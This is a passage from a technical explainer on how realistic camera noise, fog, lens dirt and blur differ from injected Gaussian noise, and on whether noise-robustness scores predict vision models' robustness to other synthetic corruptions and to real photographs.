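where $\mu_e$ is the average number of electrons freed by light, $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the noise in darkness (in electrons), and $K$ is the number of grey values per electron. The last term is the variance of the rounding error. Researchers call this a Poisson-Gaussian model.

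Take an invented camera with values from 0 to 4,095, $K = 0.25$ and $\sigma_d = 5$:

| | Dark pixel | Bright pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons freed by light | 25 | 10,000 |
| Grey value above black | 6.25 | 2,500 |
| Variance | 0.25² × (25 + 25) + 1/12 = 3.2 | 0.25² × (10,000 + 25) + 1/12 = 626.6 |
| Standard deviation | 1.8 | 25 |
| Signal divided by noise | 3.5 | 100 |

Ordinary Gaussian noise uses the same $\sigma$ for both pixels. Matching their average variance gives $\sigma = 17.7$, which is ten times too strong for the dark pixel and about 30% too weak for the bright one. This noise would hide the dark pixel's signal, which the real camera can still detect.

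When preparing an image for viewing, most cameras apply a gamma curve, which brightens the dark areas and changes the noise pattern again. If the curve raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2, the dark pixel becomes the noisier of the two, with noise of about 1.7 grey levels in the final 0–255 image, compared with 0.9 in the bright pixel.

Other errors come from the layout of the chip. Most current cameras use CMOS sensors, whose readout circuits can add the same offset to every pixel in a row. Like the shared brightness change in the earlier example, a tiny offset can still affect a model that adds up many pixels, because it does not average out along the row. Sensors also have faulty pixels, which can stay too bright or too dark in every frame.

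### How EMVA 1288 measures the noise

To find $K$ and $\sigma_d$, a tester lights the sensor evenly and takes two images at each of many exposure levels. Subtracting one image from the other removes the fixed differences between pixels and leaves only the noise that changes over time. Half the variance of the difference is the noise variance of a single image. If the camera behaves as the formula assumes, a plot of this variance against the grey value above black is a straight line with slope $K$.

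For the invented camera, the tester would measure a variance of 126.6 at a grey value of 500 and 626.6 at 2,500. The line through these points has a slope of 500/2,000, or 0.25, and gives a variance of 1.65 at zero light. Subtracting 1/12 and dividing by $K^2$ gives 25, the square of the 5 electrons of noise in darkness. With a million pixels, the statistical error in each variance is about 0.14%.

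The EMVA standard treats fixed differences between pixels separately and splits their variance into parts for rows, columns and single pixels. Testers also plot a histogram of the pixel values on a logarithmic scale, where even a single faulty pixel stands out from a normal distribution. EMVA leaves users to decide how far off a pixel must be to count as defective, because some applications tolerate outliers better than others.

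The EMVA 1288 standard is now moving to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Transformation of EMVA 1288 into ISO 24942* (Wiley Industry News, 2025) reports that an ISO working group is developing release 4.1 further. The project began in September 2024, according to *Cameras and image sensors used for machine vision applications*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

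An engineer with these measurements can inject noise of the right strength at each brightness, but only into raw values. EMVA's linear method assumes that the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at every other, and it excludes cameras that have already demosaiced, denoised or sharpened the image. (A companion document covers a wider range of cameras.)

Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, so demosaicing software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. If it averages two neighbours, the noise in the estimate has half their variance and a correlation of 0.71 with the noise in each. Denoising can then smooth fine grain into larger blotches, sharpening exaggerates differences at edges, and JPEG compression spreads errors across blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. The earlier experiment with JPEG-compressed noise showed that small changes of this kind can matter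 a great deal.

### Denoisers on real photographs

Denoising researchers faced the same problem as testers of perception models. For years they judged their methods on photographs with added Gaussian noise. Some later checked whether the rankings held for real noise. The experiments below concern Gaussian noise alone rather than an average over many kinds of corruption. They score the cleaned image, so they are only indirect evidence about perception models.

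Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, took pairs of pictures of 50 scenes with four cameras, from a smartphone to a full-frame model. They took the nearly clean picture in each pair with the camera's lowest amplification and a long exposure. For the noisy one, they raised the amplification and shortened the exposure by the same factor, which should leave the brightness unchanged. They then corrected small shifts, brightness errors and lighting changes, and cut 1,000 test images from the results.

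The comparison covered eight denoisers. One was BM3D, an established method that averages similar patches of an image. Two newer methods, MLP (a neural network) and TNRD, were trained on Gaussian noise. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better and an increase of 3 decibels means half the squared error.

| Method | Raw values | Raw values, noise made roughly Gaussian | Processed images |
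|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 39.39 | 39.39 | 29.98 |
| BM3D | 46.63 | 47.14 | 34.61 |
| MLP | 42.70 | 45.70 | 34.14 |
| TNRD | 44.98 | 45.69 | 29.92 |

BM3D scored highest of all eight methods on raw values, with or without the change to the noise, although earlier tests with synthetic noise had suggested that newer methods such as TNRD were better. MLP left about two and a half times as much squared error as BM3D. On processed images, another older method, K-SVD, scored highest at 36.55, but BM3D still beat MLP and TNRD, and TNRD gave no useful improvement. When Plötz and Roth applied BM3D to the raw values and then processed the result, the final image scored 37.86, with about half as much error as when they applied BM3D after processing.

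This does not prove that the shape of the noise caused the change in ranking. The real noise was weak, equivalent to a $\sigma$ of about 2.74 on the 0–255 scale, whereas researchers usually tested at 10 or more. The available MLP models were trained for much stronger noise, at levels of 10, 25 and 35. That mismatch does not explain TNRD's poor results, because Plötz and Roth trained ten versions of it at levels from about 0.03 to 25. But TNRD also lost when they first transformed the raw values to make the noise roughly Gaussian, so its poor results may be partly due to the raw images themselves, which look different from ordinary photographs.

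The published rankings also did not hold on *RENOIR* (2014), an earlier collection of real low-light photographs by Anaya and Barbu. Three denoising methods that had equalled or beaten BM3D on small grey images with synthetic noise did worse than BM3D on real noise. This evidence is weaker because Plötz and Roth found signs of misaligned image pairs in the collection and showed that leaving such errors uncorrected makes the noise look much more correlated between pixels than it is.

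Later in 2017, *Chaining Identity Mapping Modules for Image Denoising* reported that a new network trained on synthetic noise had overtaken BM3D on Plötz and Roth's photographs. Methods trained on synthetic noise therefore did not necessarily fail on real noise, but the synthetic scores of the time were an unreliable guide for choosing between methods.

### What was missing from the Gaussian model

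In *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020) took pictures in a dark room with the lens cap on, so that only the camera's electronics contributed noise. After subtracting each row's offset, they found that most of the read noise followed a normal distribution, but extreme values were more common than that distribution would produce. A heavy-tailed distribution fitted better, with an $R^2$ of 0.972 against 0.886 in one example (1 would be a perfect fit). One likely cause is defects in the silicon that trap electrons and release them at random.

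They then trained the same denoising network on increasingly realistic synthetic noise and tested it on real photographs. The fuller version of the study, Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, gives the following scores for photographs taken with 1/250 of the normal exposure:

| Noise in the training images | PSNR | Gain |
|---|---|---|
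| Gaussian, same strength everywhere | 34.83 | – |
| Gaussian, stronger in bright areas | 35.67 | 0.84 |
| Exact Poisson noise instead of the Gaussian approximation | 37.27 | 1.60 |
| Heavy-tailed read noise added | 38.20 | 0.93 |
| Colour offset added | 40.44 | 2.24 |
| Row noise added | 40.55 | 0.11 |
| Rounding added | 40.60 | 0.05 |
| Real noisy photographs | 40.59 | – |

The complete model worked as well as training on real noise, and the plain Gaussian model left almost four times as much squared error. The largest gain came from the colour offset, a small constant error that differs between the colour channels. In very dark photographs the camera amplifies this error along with the signal, so an offset of half a grey value becomes 125 after amplification by 250. Every pixel of the same colour shares it, so averaging over pixels does not remove it. (Each gain depends partly on the order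 in which Wei and colleagues added the components.)

The benefit also depended on the camera. In Wei and colleagues' 2020 experiments, at 1/100 of the normal exposure, the realistic model outperformed Gaussian noise that grows with brightness by 2.9 decibels on a Sony camera and 1.5 on a Nikon. On two Canon cameras, the Gaussian version scored slightly higher in three of four tests. Wei and colleagues also accept that brightness-dependent Gaussian noise describes daylight and moderately dark scenes well. For raw images in ordinary light, an engineer can therefore fix most of the problem by letting $\sigma$ vary with brightness.

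### Fog, glare, dirt and movement

No choice of $\sigma$ makes Gaussian noise resemble fog, because fog depends on distance. A standard model of fog gives the brightness of an object at distance $r$ as

$$I = J e^{-\beta r} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta r}\right),$$

where $J$ is the object's brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ is its density. With $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast, one at 50 metres keeps 22%, and one at 100 metres keeps 5%. Fog thus removes the distant pedestrians first and replaces them with a smooth grey. It adds almost no grain, so a model could cope well with noise and still have no way to find these people.

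Unlike Gaussian noise, dirt on the lens covers one patch of the image and leaves the rest untouched. Suppose a spot blacks out 1% of an image, where the pixels had a value of 128. The mean squared error over the image is 0.01 × 128², or 164, the same as for Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 12.8$. The noise would make the whole image slightly grainy, but the spot could hide a pedestrian. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) makes a similar point about image-quality scores, which can stay high when a local fault covers a pedestrian or a stop sign. ("ADAS" stands for advanced driver assistance systems.) The paper's health score for cameras gives lens occlusion a weight of 1.84 and sensor noise 1.05, though these weights reflect a judgement about risk, not a measurement.

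Dirt also stays on the lens from one frame to the next. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, independently at random, the chance that it misses ten frames in a row is about 1 in 10 billion. But when a dirty lens causes the miss, the detector will probably miss the pedestrian in the next frame too.

Motion blur depends on speed, distance and exposure time. A cyclist crossing at 10 metres per second moves 10 centimetres during a 1/100-second exposure. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels, this produces a smear of 10 pixels at a distance of 10 metres and 2 pixels at 50 metres. Motion blur is therefore worst for nearby objects, unlike fog, which affects distant objects most.

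The table compares these perturbations with Gaussian noise:

| Perturbation | Distance | Part of the image | Time | Scene content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No effect | Equal everywhere | New in every frame | No effect |
| Raw sensor noise | No direct effect | Varies with brightness; some rows and pixels worse | Mostly new in every frame; faulty pixels stay | Depends on brightness |
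| Fog | Worse far away | Worst where the scene is distant | Usually changes slowly | Hides low-contrast objects first |
| Rain | Near drops form streaks; distant rain acts like haze | Everywhere; patches where drops sit on the lens | Streaks change every frame; drops on the lens can stay | Streaks show best against dark backgrounds |
| Spray | Hides what lies beyond it | Mostly behind other vehicles | Flickers, but lasts as long as one follows the vehicle | Depends on traffic, speed and water on the road |
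| Glare | Little effect | Strongest near the light source | Lasts until the angle changes | Depends on the sun, lamps and shiny surfaces |
| Dirt on the lens | Covers near and far alike | Fixed patches | Lasts until something removes it | Independent of the scene |
| Motion blur | Usually worse close up; equal at all distances if the camera rotates | Differs between objects | Follows speed and exposure time | Worst for fast objects |
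| Exposure change | No effect | Everywhere; the brightest or darkest areas lose all detail | Often brief, as at a tunnel exit | Depends on the brightness of the scene |

Real perturbations also occur together. In a dark scene, a camera can keep the shutter open longer, which increases blur, or amplify the signal, which makes the noise more visible. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park et al., 2024) varied these settings on a real camera to build a test set of photographs. A noise test that changes only $\sigma$ doesn't combine noise with low light or blur.

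Perturbations that look alike can also behave differently, so Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, classify image faults by cause as well as by appearance. Poor focus, movement and smoothing by the camera's software can all blur an image. Blur from poor focus varies with depth, blur from movement depends on each object's path, and software often smooths the whole image evenly. They warn that a detector that tolerates synthetic Gaussian blur may still fail under the other kinds. They also show that two software packages produce different amounts of "Gaussian blur" at the same severity level, so severity levels may not match between tests.

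### Rare pixels and rare conditions

Heavy tails can occur in the values of single pixels, as in the read noise that Wei and colleagues measured, or in how often severe conditions occur, as with weather that is clear for most hours and severe for a few. Extremes in scattered pixels can average out, as the earlier calculation for a linear model showed, but severe conditions affect every pixel at once.

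Real perturbations can differ from injected noise even when their overall error statistics match. One camera might read 1% of its pixels wrongly in every frame, while another reads every pixel wrongly in 1% of its frames. If the error sizes follow the same distribution, both cameras produce the same histogram of pixel errors. Software can usually repair the first camera's images by replacing each bad pixel with an average of its neighbours. The second camera produces no usable images for 36 seconds in every hour, perhaps all in one stretch. An engineer could therefore match the error histogram exactly, including its heavy tail, and still build a test that omits the dangerous case, in which whole frames are lost.

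### Koopman's argument about surprises

The cases above involve known conditions, but Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, is concerned with events that developers have not thought of. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), he argued that developers may be unable to make a vehicle safe enough by driving it and fixing each failure as it occurs. This process works if a few kinds of surprise cause most failures, but works badly if there are very many kinds, each extremely rare, that together still occur often.

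An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a vehicle meets one dangerous surprise per 1,000 hours. In one world, these surprises come from 100 kinds, each occurring once per 100,000 hours. In another, they come from a million kinds, each occurring once per billion hours. In both, developers drive for 500,000 hours and permanently fix every kind they meet.

| | 100 kinds | 1,000,000 kinds |
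|---|---|---|
| Surprises before any fixes | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Chance that a given kind never appears in testing | $e^{-5}$ = 0.7% | $e^{-0.0005}$ = 99.95% |
| Surprises after testing and fixing | 1 per 148,000 hours | about 1 per 1,000 hours |

In the second world, developers would fix about 500 problems, but the vehicle would be hardly any safer. Another 500,000 hours would change little, which is the "ceiling" in Koopman's title. He concluded that automated vehicles must also be able to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

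A team can get some evidence from its own records about whether real roads are like the first world or the second. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the share of future events that will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If nearly all of 500 recorded surprises are of kinds seen only once, then nearly all future surprises will probably be of new kinds too.

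A developer could reply that the example treats every kind of surprise as separate, when a good fix often covers many related kinds. A detector that has learned to recognise a person in one unusual costume may also recognise people in others. If each fix in the second world covered 10,000 kinds, its million kinds would form only 100 groups, and testing would work as well as in the first. Koopman accepts that generalising from observed events helps, so the disagreement is about how widely each fix generalises. Raising $\sigma$ in a noise test cannot show this, because it strengthens a familiar perturbation without introducing a new one.

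## Does resistance to Gaussian noise carry over to other synthetic corruptions?

Researchers can study this with software alone, because they can apply Gaussian noise and other synthetic corruptions to the same images. They usually train one network on clean images and another on noisy ones, then compare the two on corruptions that neither saw in training. Results in 2018 suggested that resistance to Gaussian noise didn't carry over to other corruptions. By 2020, researchers had found that it often does, with fog and low contrast as the main exceptions.

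### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each network was trained on one kind of image, such as blurred, low-contrast or noisy photographs, and then tested on all the other kinds.

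Networks trained on a distortion beat human observers by a large margin on that distortion. The training helped slightly on a few other distortions and hurt performance on others. Uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random value from a fixed range with all values equally likely, looks much like salt-and-pepper noise to people. The most surprising failure was that a network trained on either noise scored close to chance on the other.

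Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on every distortion except one of the two noises. These networks did well on all eight distortions used in training but scored only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise, compared with above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Neither type of noise was Gaussian, and both tests could be severe. The software converted each photograph to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the noise more than three times as strong relative to the picture. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mild noise on an otherwise normal image.

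### Better results from tuned noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained a much better result with Gaussian noise. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and continued training it with noise added to half of the images in each batch. This worked better than training with noise from scratch. Of the noise strengths they tried, $\sigma = 0.5$ on the 0–1 scale worked best.

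Average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% before, 75.9% after). Some of this gain was expected because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise and two similar corruptions, shot and impulse noise. These three accounted for about three fifths of the improvement. Accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the training also helped with them, but less.

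Rusak and colleagues then replaced Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, the generator, which turned normally distributed random values into noise with some other distribution. The noise was still independent for each pixel, and its total size was fixed. The generator was trained to make the classifier err as often as possible, while the classifier was trained to resist the noise. Half of the training images stayed clean, 30% carried the generator's current noise, and 20% carried noise from its earlier stages so that the classifier would stay resistant to it.

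This made the classifier far more resistant to Gaussian noise. Before any noise training, the median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause a mistake was 39. It was 75 after training with Gaussian noise and 137 after training with learned noise. But that second large increase added only 0.6 points to accuracy on the 12 other corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent for several versions of the same network:

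| Training | Gaussian noise | 12 corruptions other than noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 29 | 42.3 | 46 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise, five strengths | 67 | 45.2 | 45 | 41 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 58 | 47.1 | 44 | 39 |
| Learned noise | 65 | 47.7 | 44 | 43 |
| AugMix (blends of other image changes) | 41 | 50.4 | 47 | 51 |

All four special methods beat ordinary training in both of the first two columns, but their ranking in the second column is almost the reverse of their ranking in the first. An engineer who chose by Gaussian noise alone would pick the one of the four with the lowest average on the other corruptions.

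### Fine and coarse detail

None of the three noise-trained networks improved in fog, and at low contrast they gained at most four points. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency.

Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In a row of 32 pixels, a pattern with one cycle brightens and darkens gradually, while one with 16 cycles alternates between light and dark at every pixel. Low frequencies make up broad areas such as sky and road, high frequencies make up fine texture and grain, and sharp edges contain both.

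The Fourier transform calculates how much of each pattern an image contains. For a grey image of $N \times N$ pixels, it is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{r,c} x_{rc}\,e^{-2\pi i(ur + vc)/N},$$

where $x_{rc}$ is the pixel value in row $r$ and column $c$, and $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of cycles down and across the image. The size of $F(u,v)$ gives the pattern's strength, and its angle gives the position of the stripes.

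If the image is pure Gaussian noise, $F(u,v)$ is a sum of $N^2$ independent terms, each with variance $\sigma^2$, so its average squared strength is $N^2\sigma^2$ at every frequency. An image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 frequencies, so the nine lowest contain about 0.9% of the noise's energy. In photographs, by contrast, low frequencies are much stronger than high ones.

Reducing contrast changes mainly these low frequencies. Multiplying the contrast by $k$ changes each pixel from $x$ to $m + k(x - m)$, where $m$ is the average brightness. The change is $-(1-k)(x-m)$, a fainter negative of the photograph, so it has the same mixture of frequencies. Synthetic fog adds a smooth haze, which is also mostly low-frequency.

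A network trained with noise can learn to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse detail. That should help against corruptions that disturb fine detail and hurt against those that disturb coarse detail. Yin and colleagues tested this by adding one striped pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always at the same total strength. An ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training greatly reduced the mistakes at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest.

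Their results on the standard corruptions fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised accuracy from 68% to 92% under shot noise and from 73% to 90% on pixelated images, but lowered it from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% at low contrast. The next table compares their ImageNet results with those of Rusak and colleagues, with accuracy in percent before and after Gaussian noise training:

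| Corruption | Yin and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 → 69.6 | 29 → 58 |
| Impulse noise | 42.1 → 67.9 | 24 → 57 |
| Frosted glass | 41.9 → 52.2 | 27 → 38 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 → 61.7 | 45 → 55 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 → 70.0 | 53 → 62 |
| Brightness | 69.8 → 66.9 | 68 → 68 |
| Fog | 57.2 → 47.4 | 46 → 44 |
| Low contrast | 44.5 → 35.8 | 39 → 39 |

(The starting values differ partly because Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG-compressed copies of the benchmark.)

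An average can hide or exaggerate these losses, depending on how it is calculated. On CIFAR-10, noise training raised the average accuracy over all corruptions from 77% to 83%, but the mean corruption error, measured relative to the ordinary network, improved only from 100 to 98. That score compares error rates as ratios, so the rise in fog error from 10% to 28% counted as a 2.8-fold increase.

The best evidence for the frequency explanation is that filtering out some frequencies produces the trade-off between noise and fog without any noise training. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks behind such filters. Removing the highest frequencies raised accuracy from 44.9% to 49.0% under Gaussian noise but lowered it from 57.2% to 40.3% in fog. Removing the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy to 39.8% under noise and raised it to 64.6% in fog.

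Training on adversarial perturbations can produce a much larger imbalance. Rusak and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-152 with an adversarially trained version that also had extra denoising layers. Under Gaussian noise, the two scored almost the same, at 35.7% and 35.2%. In synthetic fog, the ordinary network scored 49.1% and the adversarially trained one scored 4.6%.

However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although the network had become more resistant to low-frequency noise. They suggest that networks cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because photographs carry so much of their information there. The noise also matched only the strength of fog's patterns and not their position, so it formed random blotches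 instead of a haze that fits the scene.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) also describes resistance to fog and low contrast as harder to achieve than resistance to high-frequency corruptions. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) suggests that a network must use a broad range of frequencies to cope with weather and digital corruptions.

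A model can still do well on both noise and fog. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes that its developers chose to improve accuracy on clean images. Even without its brightness and contrast changes, AutoAugment raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 68% to 78% under shot noise, from 90% to 95% in fog and from 82% to 95% at low contrast.

### Why Geirhos and Rusak reached different answers

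The frequency explanation accounts for the uneven gains that Rusak and colleagues measured, but not for the failure that Geirhos and colleagues found. Uniform noise drawn independently for each pixel has the same flat spectrum as Gaussian noise. Salt-and-pepper noise is also strong at high frequencies, although it lowers average contrast too, because it replaces pixel values instead of adding to them. If frequency were all that mattered, training on either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise should have helped with the other.

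The training method and the severity of the test are more likely explanations. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used far stronger noise. They also kept half of the images clean and started from a trained network, whereas the single-noise networks in the earlier experiment learned almost entirely from distorted images. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference mattered.

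Other results confirm that resistance can spread between types of noise. In both columns of the table above, training with Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy under impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise. Yin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on every available corruption except the one in the test, which raised accuracy under impulse noise from 54% to 90%. In the similar test by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks had stayed near chance.

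Tuning also seems to reduce the harm to fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, at strengths from zero to 0.4, and their network lost about ten points in fog and nine at low contrast. Rusak and colleagues left half of the images clean, and their network lost two points in fog and none at low contrast. The clean images may have preserved the network's existing ability to recognize faint scenes. But even the tuned version gained nothing on either corruption, so a better score under Gaussian noise was still no evidence of a better score in synthetic fog.

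### How similar the training is to the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a more general rule. An augmentation is a change that software makes to training images, such as a shift, a rotation or added noise. They suspected that an augmentation helps most when the images it produces resemble those produced by the test corruption, even if the two are computed differently. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like motion blur, and networks trained that way did better on motion blur even though it wasn't in their training data.

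To measure resemblance, they passed images through a trained classifier and recorded the values in its last hidden layer, called features. If $h(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, the effect of a change $t$ is the average shift it causes:

$$f(t) = \text{average over images of } \bigl[h(t(x)) - h(x)\bigr].$$

The minimal sample distance is the distance from the corruption's average effect $\bar f_c$ to the nearest effect in a large sample $A$ of augmentations:

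$$d = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert.$$

The measure uses the nearest training example because a network can learn from rare ones. When Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. Averaging all the training changes would have hidden this effect.

They then trained CIFAR-10 networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). The measure worked badly for brightness and failed to predict how well AutoAugment performed on fog.

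If the gains come from the training noise resembling the test corruptions, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble it. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary network would have about the same error on both sets, and its error was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. A network trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set. Its advantage over the ordinary network therefore fell from 8.8 points to 1.1.

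A version of Rusak and colleagues' learned noise, in which neighbouring pixels could be related, kept more of its advantage, with errors of 48.8% and 53.9%. Its effect varied widely between corruptions. It almost halved the error on "blue noise", which is mostly fine grain, from 68.6% to 35.8%, but raised the error on "brown noise", which varies slowly across the image, from 37.5% to 41.0%. Noise training may therefore not help against a corruption with coarse detail, even one called noise.

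Five strong networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not do consistently worse on the new set, which suggests that the new corruptions were not simply harder. A noise-trained model's score under Gaussian noise is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle unfamiliar corruptions. Its score on all of ImageNet-C may also overstate its robustness, since that benchmark includes several corruptions similar to the training noise.

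### Large pretrained models

All of these experiments used older, small or medium-sized networks. Current models learn from far more varied images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, as fairly robust to many common corruptions, and suggests that their training data contain many images with these corruptions.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often changing an image turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, and averaged this rate over six groups of changes, including random perturbations, masks and ImageNet-C. The rate fell by about 3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and 13 for each tenfold increase in model size. Because these figures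 are averages over all six groups, they do not show whether models that resist Gaussian noise also resist the other changes.

In a smaller experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became more resistant to patterns with new shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. This fits what Mintun and colleagues found, although ResNet-50 is an old type of network.

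In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open vision-language models with 49 kinds of image change. On a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, mild Gaussian noise did not lower accuracy on average, while strong shot noise lowered it by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model family. The largest drop, 26 to 34 points, came from the strongest level of a resampling operation called upsampling, a weakness that a Gaussian noise test would not reveal.

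Strong shot noise was among the five most harmful strong corruptions for three of the nine models in the main comparison, while fog and low contrast were not in the top five for any model. Those three models therefore lost more accuracy to shot noise than to fog or low contrast at the chosen strengths. Higher severity did not always make a corruption harder. The Qwen models lost an average of 7 points with mild frosted glass but only 4 with strong frosted glass.

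Robot-control models give a more direct comparison. *StableVLA* (2026) reports how often such a model completed simulated tasks when software corrupted its camera images. These are the success rates, in percent, at the highest of five severities:

| Group of tasks | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 72.2 | 9.4 | 25.6 | 6.0 |
| Object | 96.0 | 83.0 | 98.6 | 4.2 |
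| Goal | 97.2 | 41.8 | 75.4 | 64.6 |
| Long | 93.2 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 8.0 |

Fog did less harm than noise in every task group. Low contrast did much more harm than noise on the object tasks but much less on the goal tasks. On the object tasks, success fell abruptly from 98.2% at the fourth level of contrast reduction to 4.2% at the fifth. On a second benchmark, CALVIN, the score was 0.46 or 0.47 under all three corruptions, so its results don't distinguish between them.

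Noise scores still differ from fog and contrast scores, but which are higher depends on the model and task. The evidence is more limited than for the older classifiers, and robot success depends on control as well as perception. These results also come from testing each model on different corruptions, without comparing models trained with and without noise, so they don't show whether adding Gaussian noise to a large model's training would still make it worse in fog.

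## Do synthetic scores predict accuracy on real photographs?

The tests so far compared one synthetic corruption with another, but researchers have also compared synthetic scores with accuracy on unedited photographs. In 2020, a large comparison of image classifiers found that the average score on synthetic corruptions poorly predicted which classifiers would do unusually well on new photographs. In later experiments with real cameras, training on synthetic distortions helped a great deal with some badly captured photographs and hardly at all with others.

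The classifiers in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, even those in an experiment published in 2026, so the results do not cover the newest models.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Many of the conditions were synthetic, such as noise, blur and adversarial perturbations. The others were collections of images that nobody had modified for the test. The paper calls these natural distribution shifts, but the photographs need not show bad weather or come from a poor camera.

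One of these collections is ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that other researchers gathered by repeating the procedure used to build the original ImageNet test set. People classify the two sets about equally well, but models are less accurate on the new one.

Raw scores on such a set partly reflect how accurate a classifier is on ordinary images, and effective robustness is meant to correct for that. Taori and colleagues give the example of two models:

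| | Ordinary test images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model B is slightly more accurate on the new images, but only because it started much higher. To remove this advantage, Taori and colleagues first worked out what accuracy to expect. They took 78 standard classifiers, trained on the usual ImageNet images without any special method for robustness, and fitted a line that predicts accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the ordinary ones. (They first converted each accuracy $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100% and gave a better fit.) If $\beta(x)$ is the prediction for a classifier with ordinary accuracy $x$, then the effective robustness of a classifier $f$ is

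$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr).$$

Suppose standard classifiers that score 80% on ordinary images typically score 68% on the new ones, and those that score 90% typically score 80%. Model A scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on the new ones, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68 = 7 points. Model B scores 90% and 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

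A classifier can have high effective robustness and still be a bad choice. For example, a training method might lower a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 60% on the original test set and from 68% to 55% on the new images. If the line predicts 48% on the new images for a classifier with 60% on the original test set, the classifier's effective robustness is 7 points, even though it makes far more mistakes on the new images than before. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new images that a method causes, which here is −13 points.

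On ImageNetV2, the line fitted the standard classifiers with an $r^2$ (the share of the variation it explains) that rounded to 1.00. An engineer could therefore predict a standard classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 from an ordinary accuracy test, without adding noise. A synthetic test is useful here only if it can identify the classifiers that depart from the line.

### What the synthetic scores predicted

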